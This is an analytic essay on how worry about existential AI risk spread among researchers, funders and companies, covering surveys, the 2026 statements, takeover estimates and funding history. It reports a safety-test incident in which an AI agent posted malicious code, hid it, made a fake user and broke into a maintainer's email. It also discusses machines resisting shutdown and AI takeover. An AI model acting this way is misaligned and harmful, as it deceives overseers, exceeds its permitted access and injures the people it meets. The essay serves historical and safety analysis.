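- He told RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that it happened at the beginning of 2023, while he was trying to make AI use less energy.
- Noema, a magazine, attributes his "epiphany" to the release of GPT-4.

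Google announced PaLM in April 2022, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. All three could have contributed, but the differences show how hard it is to date a change of mind from later interviews. Hinton also told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored" the threat to humanity's existence, which only partly fits his conversation with Bostrom.

PaLM's explanation of a joke was new evidence, while Hinton's energy research led him to something closer to an argument. Identical digital networks can each learn from different material and then share what they have learned by exchanging the strengths of their connections, whereas people have to teach one another slowly, in words. According to the New Statesman, Hinton had long believed that digital intelligence could not surpass biological intelligence, but he now decided that it might be better. Networks could have shared their connection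 strengths in the 1980s too, so the argument seems to have felt important only once a machine understood jokes.

Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, had encountered premise 3 by October 2019. That month he joined a public Facebook discussion in which Russell argued that a machine sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Bengio asked LeCun what he thought of Russell's point, but didn't start campaigning on AI risk until 2023. That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that systems such as ChatGPT had surprised him, and that human-level AI, which he had thought was decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades.

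Bengio's case is good evidence that hearing the argument was not enough. He had known the reasoning for more than three years but acted on it only after new systems made him revise his timeline. He also explained that it is hard to accept that one's life's work may be dangerous, and that he probably hadn't wanted to think about it. If so, the new systems may have mattered mostly because they made the question harder to avoid.

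The two men also cannot count as independent cases. They had been friends and colleagues for decades and changed their minds within months of each other, so one may have influenced the other.

### What surveys of researchers found

Surveys don't depend on anyone's memory of changing sides. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom sent a survey to 549 people and received 170 replies. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a median forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at about one in three. But many had attended specialist conferences on the theory of AI or on building general intelligence, so they weren't typical AI researchers.

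The research group AI Impacts has run a more consistent series, which asks authors at leading AI conferences.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even odds of machines that outdo people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance that the long-run result is extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 69% | 70% |

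Researchers had to assume that such machines would exist when they answered the question about an extremely bad result, so their answers measure the second factor. The median answer did not change in seven years. The forecast date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, even though machine perception kept improving. It then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, the year of ChatGPT. This is what one would expect if language ability changed researchers' views about when powerful AI will arrive but had little effect on their views about what it would do.

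The last row, support for more safety research, is the closest the series comes to measuring recognition. That support rose by 20 points while the forecast date barely moved, and by only one point when the date jumped, so shorter forecasts can't explain the rise. However, the surveys defined safety research broadly, and some of the people who wanted more of it may have been thinking of driverless cars or biased software.

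The answers also depend on the wording. In 2023 one random group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Half the group said 5 per cent or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27 per cent, which means a large minority was much more worried than the median suggests. Another group estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same disaster. Their median was 10 per cent, although a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that, across the survey's questions, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent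 of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Low response rates make these shares uncertain. If every researcher who did not answer the 2023 survey would have given less than 10 per cent, the true share would be only 6 to 8 per cent. That assumption is extreme, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes efforts to reduce nonresponse bias. Still, results depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience gave a mean of 50.5 per cent to almost the same question.

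A larger survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, had a response rate of only 4 per cent. It asked people to describe their worries in their own words. *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that about 3 per cent raised a threat to human existence. This is consistent with the other surveys, because someone who thinks extinction has a 5 per cent chance may well write about misinformation first. But it suggests that in much of the field, people would admit the danger when asked and seldom thought about it otherwise.

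The series has no later round. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, wrote in July 2025 that results from 2024 "should be out soon" (AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), published in November 2026, still uses the 2023 figures to represent researchers' views. A different survey, reported that month by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This contrasts strikingly with the comfort of 2009, but the question was about policy, so the result can't be added to a series of probability estimates.

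### The statements of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of progress accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI progress. Horvitz and Selman had reported scepticism about both the acceleration and the loss of control.

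Researchers at AI companies signed the joint appeal even though commercial investment was expected to keep them quiet. Perhaps a joint appeal is easier to sign because it asks every company to slow down together, so no single company loses its lead. Some went further on their own. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The same paper describes Good's old idea as now "considered a real possibility".

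The fullest warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, with Hinton as host. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" and that no person could stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called the chance of this within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He put the chance at about 10 per cent for the next year alone, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

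Christiano, though, was already worried about AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) had listed his probability of doom as 46 per cent, in a table where "doom" means different things for different people. His alarm had become more urgent, but the overall level of risk he saw may have changed little. He said the previous three to six months looked roughly like what he would expect to see shortly before something very bad.

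One of his examples was of a kind no author before 2010 could have used. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts how, during a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an AI agent working on an assigned challenge posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the code's maintainers stood in its way, it hid what it had done, created a fake user to argue on its side and broke into a maintainer's email. This incident bears on the second factor, because an ordinary task led the agent to treat people as obstacles, whereas better perception or language is evidence about when powerful machines will arrive. The agent may also have been imitating tricks from human writing, but the maintainer would have been harmed either way.

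Hinton told the same audience that he and his peers had assumed throughout their careers that neural networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing. He now called premise 2 the central difficulty.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also revised a forecast that month, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development". Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. AI's rapid advance in mathematics led Patel to expect it to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. But the forecast is about timing, and a reader could accept it and still expect such AI to be harmless.

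### People who saw the same progress

LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and followed the progress as closely as they did, but his estimate of the risk is far lower. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives it as less than 0.01 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for Bengio and 10 to 20 per cent for Hinton.

Different expectations about timing can't account for that gap. Even if Hinton were certain that powerful AI will arrive, he would have to put the chance that it leads to disaster at 10 per cent or more. Suppose LeCun gave powerful AI only a 10 per cent chance of ever arriving, which is far more pessimistic about its arrival than anything he has said. To reach 0.01 per cent, he would still have to put the chance that it leads to disaster at 0.1 per cent or less. They therefore differ at least a hundredfold on how likely such AI is to cause disaster.

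Ng's views are hard to reconcile with Selman's explanation in particular. He sat on the AAAI panel and then helped to start Google's deep-learning project, which in 2012 trained a network to recognise cats in video frames. Few people were better placed to see machine perception starting to work, yet in 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The early authors took the danger seriously before computers had working perception or fluent language. A program that played checkers was enough to worry Wiener, and Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* when computers could barely tell a cat from a dog. Ng and LeCun were not persuaded even after computers gained both abilities. Such progress was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make a particular researcher worry, but it could still have raised the number who do. The jump in forecasts between 2022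 and 2023 is the best evidence that it did.

LeCun's reasons show the limits of that influence. He argues that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, and that engineers can give machines goals that keep them obedient. Yudkowsky had accepted the first claim in 2001, but under premise 3 even a machine with no urge to dominate has a use for power. Someone who rejects that premise would have no more reason to fear AI even if it surpassed every living mathematician.

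## What the founding organisations and their funders added

In the surveys, researchers' support for safety work grew between 2016 and 2022 while their forecasts barely moved, so faster progress doesn't explain the growth well. Donors were paying for AI safety fellowships, research groups and conferences in those years, and this promotion may explain it instead.

What a promoter added depends on what would probably have happened without it. Suppose a group held a conference in 2015, and someone else would otherwise have held a similar one in 2018. The group then brought recognition of AI risk forward by up to three years, but that recognition would have come anyway. The group may also have influenced the form it took, such as whether researchers worried about extinction or about driverless cars.

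Promotion was not enough by itself. The Singularity Institute had existed for more than eight years when the AAAI panel met at Asilomar in 2009, and most of the panel remained sceptical.

### A stage for outside authors

The institute held a Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012. Singularity University, which Ray Kurzweil co-founded, bought the name in 2012. Omohundro's 2007 talk is the best-documented case of an outside author speaking at a summit. His website, Self-Aware Systems, also lists talks at the Australian summit in 2011, at an Oxford conference that Bostrom's institute sponsored in December 2012, and at a 2013 meeting of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

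But the website also lists many talks that neither founding organisation arranged. About 45,000 people watched the online broadcast of a 2009 conference in California where he spoke. He would almost certainly have published his argument without the summits, though fewer investors and futurists might have heard it.

The summits may also have put off some academics. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes the 2010 programme, which included talks called "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies". A computer scientist who came across the risk argument alongside such talks could easily have dismissed it with the rest. Nobody has measured whether the summits attracted more supporters to the argument than they drove away.

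### *Superintelligence* and its readers

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, called the book "a dense meditation" and reported that it had become a *New York Times* best-seller.

Several readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later had power over AI. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen on this topic" in his February 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*. The technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth read it on a flight and posted his notes for friends as *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*. In 2023 he became the first chair of the British government's AI taskforce,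 which grew into the AI Safety Institute.

These people read the book, but that doesn't mean it convinced them. Russell had already decided in 2013 that the question mattered, and in May 2014 he, Stephen Hawking and two other physicists published a newspaper article warning about superintelligent machines. In June, Musk told the television channel CNBC that AI might have a dangerous outcome. Prominent people would still have warned about AI in 2014 without the book.

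The book's influence on the form of the argument is easier to see. In a post that recommends Bostrom's book, Altman wrote that a machine need not be evil to kill everyone, because most goals could make use of resources people are using now. He added that survival would probably be a useful subgoal of many other goals. This is premise 3. Hawking and Musk had mostly warned that a superior intelligence might escape human control, as Vinge had in 1993.

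AI researchers gave Bostrom's book a cooler reception. Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI, described it in *Superintelligence* (2015) as a case for heavy regulation and perhaps for restricting AI research to a few government-approved researchers. In *Machine learning futures 6* (2016), a machine-learning researcher praised Bostrom for addressing the subject but wanted to stop ideas that were "at best implausible" from spreading through the debate. Brundage, a policy researcher who later worked at Bostrom's institute and at OpenAI, gave the book a friendlier academic review in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015).

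Bostrom did not think he had won the argument either. In *A Difficult Topic* (2015), he complained that many senior intellectuals were "still unaware" of the recent thinking about superintelligence. His book on superintelligence seems to have reached executives and future officials sooner than it persuaded AI researchers.

### Puerto Rico

The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The institute held a closed conference on AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute, the scientific organising committee had eleven members, including Russell, Norvig, Horvitz, Selman and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. None of them came from MIRI or Bostrom's institute.

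The founders appeared mainly in the session on the intelligence explosion. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke there, and Yudkowsky and Vinge sat on the panel. Other sessions dealt with jobs, law and the arrival of human-level AI. The founders also had influence through funding, since Tallinn helped pay for the conference and has said that Yudkowsky's writing first drew him to the problem.

The open letter that followed called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the paper that accompanied it, reports more than 8,000 signatures. The paper's short-term priorities include unemployment, the legal liability of driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, so a person could sign without accepting any of the five premises. The signatures show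 that AI safety had become respectable, but not how many signatories expected a catastrophe.

The long-term priorities are much closer to the founders' argument. Russell and colleagues wrote that a system carrying out a task will have a "natural subgoal" of avoiding whatever would stop it, and may also seek resources. They called for research on "corrigible" systems, which don't resist shutdown or changes to their goals. MIRI and Oxford researchers had introduced that term. The paper cites six technical reports that MIRI published in 2014. Dewey, one of the paper's three authors, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

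Horvitz's hundred-year study at Stanford, which began in late 2014, gives some idea of what would have happened without the conference. The field's leaders would still have discussed loss of control, but probably as one open question among many, and quite possibly without a list of technical problems derived from premise 3. The founding organisations had spent years preparing such a list, and the conference gave academics a reason to read it.

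### Who would have paid for the research

Eleven days after that session, Musk announced a $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute. According to CSER (2015), he had already advised the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Tallinn co-founded. Most of the money was for technical research.

The first round of grants was worth about $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise be rejected. The institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications. One grant, worth $1.5 million according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, funded a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. That left an average of about $160,000 for each of the other projects.

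Open Philanthropy thought the extra projects were very unlikely to have received money from this competition without its grant, but that some would probably have found another source. It also called these the first set of grants meant explicitly for mainstream academic work on AI safety. In 2015 an academic who wanted to study how a machine could learn human values had few other places to apply. The grants therefore probably brought some research forward by several years, even if somebody would eventually have paid for it.

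The founding organisations and their funders also affected which research people did first. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and the funded projects included less deep learning than the funder had hoped. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had produced the progress that impressed Selman. The funder suspected that the small grants and long application forms had discouraged these researchers.

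Contact with the founders did not always lead to funding. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to create Open Philanthropy, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute in 2012 and declined to recommend it to donors. By March 2015 his organisation had made AI risk a priority. He had known the argument throughout, so he must have changed his assessment of it, of the people making it or of the technology.

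### The companies that changed the conditions

The founding organisations also helped some of the companies that later made AI powerful. The institute knew Shane Legg before he co-founded DeepMind. It gave him a $10,000 prize for his 2008 doctoral work, according to the biographical article *Shane Legg*.

In August 2010 another founder, Demis Hassabis, spoke at the Singularity Summit. Hodson reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the event. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel that year, according to a DT Next profile of Yudkowsky. Thiel then provided £1.4 million of the £2 million the company raised. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million.

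Hassabis would probably have started an AI company anyway. He had told a Japanese board-game master in 1997 that he planned to build a program to beat the best human Go player, and he had studied neuroscience as preparation. But few investors would have backed a company whose stated aim was general intelligence. Without the summit, DeepMind might have started later, or with too little money to hire the researchers who made it successful.

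Thiel, who funded DeepMind, had quite different motives from Yudkowsky. He had said at the 2009 summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the singularity taking too long. The institute had brought together people who feared superintelligence and people who, like Thiel, were impatient for it.

Google's purchase of DeepMind then became a reason to found OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes evidence from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would. In an email that May, Altman told Musk that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be better if somebody other than Google built it first. Musk gave OpenAI at least $38 million (Roytburg, 2026), almost four times what he pledged for safety research.

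Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. In this account, his fears took shape at a meeting with Page in 2015, but he had begun warning the public in 2014. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, and the story supported his claim that he had founded a charity. The jury sided with OpenAI, and KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he planned to appeal.

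Altman's testimony about Yudkowsky is more useful, since he had little to gain from it. In 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He didn't explain how, and he was writing more than seven years after the decision. His blog post from February 2015 partly supports his claim, because it shows he had accepted much of the founders' argument ten months before he and Musk announced the company.

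OpenAI's founders accepted the argument about AI risk but not its remedy. In an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Musk said that it was probably good to have many AIs, and Altman wanted to make the technology freely available. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog and was close to Yudkowsky's circle, answered with a parable in which both hemispheres are blown to "very predictable smithereens". The other founders had helped persuade Altman that superintelligence was dangerous, and he responded by trying to build it.

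This makes it harder to separate the effect of promoters from that of changed conditions. Bengio began campaigning after OpenAI's ChatGPT surprised him. If Yudkowsky really was critical to OpenAI's founding, he helped create one of the conditions that made his argument credible. But Google already had PaLM, the model that shocked Hinton, in April 2022, and other companies were training similar systems, so without OpenAI the surprise would probably have come somewhat later. The advance in machine perception around 2012 came largely from Hinton's group in Toronto, not from the founding organisations.

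### Did money make the worry prominent?

Critics of the field give the promoters a larger role. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They describe four activities that sustain it: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and competitions with prizes.

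These activities can reinforce one another. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, get career advice from the same community, take a job at an AI company and post research on the community's forum. Officials might then consult that person as an independent expert. If most of the experts they consult took this route, the experts' agreement may be weak evidence for their views, because the same community chose and trained them.

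Ahmed and colleagues partly attribute the ideas' move into the mainstream in 2022 to the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed. This is hard to test because FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the fund's grants stopped before most of the public discussion started. The grants can't have caused the surprise at ChatGPT, but they may have prepared people to speak about extinction in 2023, which could help explain why so many of the people journalists called then were worried about it.

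Gebru and Torres made a more hostile argument in a paper also published in 2024. They trace the ideals behind the effort to build general AI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and say that supporters of the effort use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety tests. Gebru and Torres label a set of Silicon Valley beliefs "TESCREAL", an acronym whose first letter stands for transhumanism. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether this label tells us anything.

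Their history mainly concerns why people want to build general AI, and it doesn't explain why Hinton or Bengio became afraid of it. An argument can also be sound even if the people making it have bad motives. But the charge about accountability fits part of the record, since companies did raise money and attract staff by promising to build a dangerous technology more safely than their rivals.

Defenders reply that researchers were concerned first and the money followed. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reports that Musk explained his gift this way in January 2015, saying that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and "I agree with them". Wiener had also expressed the worry in 1960, when nobody was funding work on it.

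The reply is only partly right. Russell and Selman were concerned before Musk gave any money, and Selman had a technical reason. But Musk was quoting a letter that came out of a conference Tallinn had helped to fund, and Tallinn's interest came from Yudkowsky. The nearly 300 applications don't measure earlier concern, because offering grants prompts researchers to apply. Funding and concern increased each other, and the earliest funding we can trace in this chain came from people the founders had persuaded.

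The critics are most convincing about how the field was defined and organised. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the idea that AI safety covers any research meant to reduce harm from AI. They point out that researchers and organisations often describe the field's goal more narrowly, as preventing catastrophes from future systems. Researchers who had come to the subject through biased software or driverless cars would have had little reason to define it that way. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building a separate intellectual community, researchers worried about extinction avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

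The growth in support for safety research remains the best evidence that promoters affected whether researchers recognised a problem. But many reports of biased and unreliable software appeared in the same years, and the surveys can't separate their effect from that of the promoters.

### Arguments without an organisation

De Garis publicised his argument widely but founded no institute, and Weld and Etzioni founded no organisation. In 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark revived Weld and Etzioni's 21-year-old warning about unsafe agents by quoting it.

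De Garis gave engineers no technical problem to work on, and Weld and Etzioni did not warn of a catastrophe. These omissions could also explain why no lasting movement followed, so the cases do not show that an argument needs an organisation.

Kurzweil is a useful comparison because he had what the others lacked: best-selling books, wealthy supporters, an organisation and, after 2012, the Singularity Summit's name. *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* raises the question of why Yudkowsky had such an effect on AI and Kurzweil did not. One likely answer is that Kurzweil mostly told people a good future was coming, which gave them no urgent task, while Yudkowsky told them the outcome depended on solving a problem that almost nobody was working on. If that is right, the organisation mattered because it promoted an argument that gave people something to do. With so few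 cases, though, this is only a suggestion.

### When the worry reached China

China could provide a better test because it has many AI researchers and the founding organisations had little presence there. If changed conditions were enough to produce the argument, Chinese scientists should have stated it without reading Bostrom or meeting his colleagues.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 2010 | De Garis has taught at Xiamen University |
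| Early 2015 | CITIC Press publishes a Chinese translation of *Superintelligence* |
| March 2015 | At the Boao Forum in China, Bill Gates recommends the book to Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu |
| January 2018 | Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, argues in a Chinese computing magazine that nobody should try to build strong AI |
| May 2019 | The Beijing AI Principles call for research on the risks of superintelligence |
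| May 2023 | Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| October 2023 | Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, co-writes a warning with Bengio, Hinton and others |

The translation appeared about three years before Zhou's article, the first prominent warning in this sequence by a Chinese AI scientist. By then the Chinese press had also widely reported Musk's and Hawking's fears. Contact also preceded several of the later statements. Zeng, for instance, wrote a paper with researchers from the Cambridge centre in 2020. China therefore provides no clear case of an independent formulation, though Western historians may have missed earlier Chinese texts.

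Zhou's reasoning still differed from Bostrom's, because he was concerned with a machine with its own mind and intentions, while Bostrom's paperclip maker needs only a goal. Zhou may have reached his conclusion by himself after hearing that famous people were worried, which would make it late contact or contact in drafting, but his grade is unknown.

The dates also suggest that promotion alone doesn't explain the scientists' support. Chinese readers could buy *Superintelligence* in 2015, but the most prominent scientists on the list joined international warnings about extreme risk only in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. In China, as in the West, the argument was available for years before many leading researchers were willing to endorse it publicly.

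### An argument kept ready

The most likely explanation combines the two causes. The founding organisations kept the argument in circulation, developed it and found people to work on it. When machine perception and then language processing began to work, researchers who became worried could draw on an existing explanation of the danger and an existing list of problems. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described a similar pattern in American politics, where advocates develop proposals in advance and wait for events that make officials willing to listen.

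A rough calculation shows how much this preparation could have mattered. Suppose nobody had stated premise 3 as a general claim by 2012, and each year after that there was a 10 per cent chance that somebody would, which is the rate Clancy suggests for ideas whose importance everyone can see. The chance of this happening within three years, in time for Puerto Rico, is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. Within eleven years, by 2023, it is 69 per cent. On these assumptions, the founders mostly gave researchers the argument sooner, though there is a 31 per cent chance that without them researchers would still have lacked it when Hinton left Google.

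The founders contributed less if Omohundro reached premise 3 without them, since his paper would then have been in print by 2008 anyway. But he did not build a field around it. Without the founders, researchers would have had the argument, though perhaps not the grants, the technical reports or a group of people who had already spent years on the problem.

This mixed explanation would be less plausible if historians found that many researchers had worked out premise 3 for themselves between 2012 and 2015, before reading Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Omohundro. That would suggest that nobody needed to keep the argument available. An early Chinese text with the same reasoning would suggest the same.

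Evidence that promotion worked without any change in the technology would also weaken the mixed explanation, because the promoters would then deserve more credit than it gives them. Letters or diaries would provide such evidence if they showed that most of the leading signatories in 2015 had accepted the danger before machine perception improved. So would a survey showing that the researchers who asked for more safety work between 2016 and 2022 had catastrophe in mind and had heard about it from the founders' circle. AI Impacts could still ask its earlier respondents about this, though their memories of what persuaded them may be no better than Hinton's.
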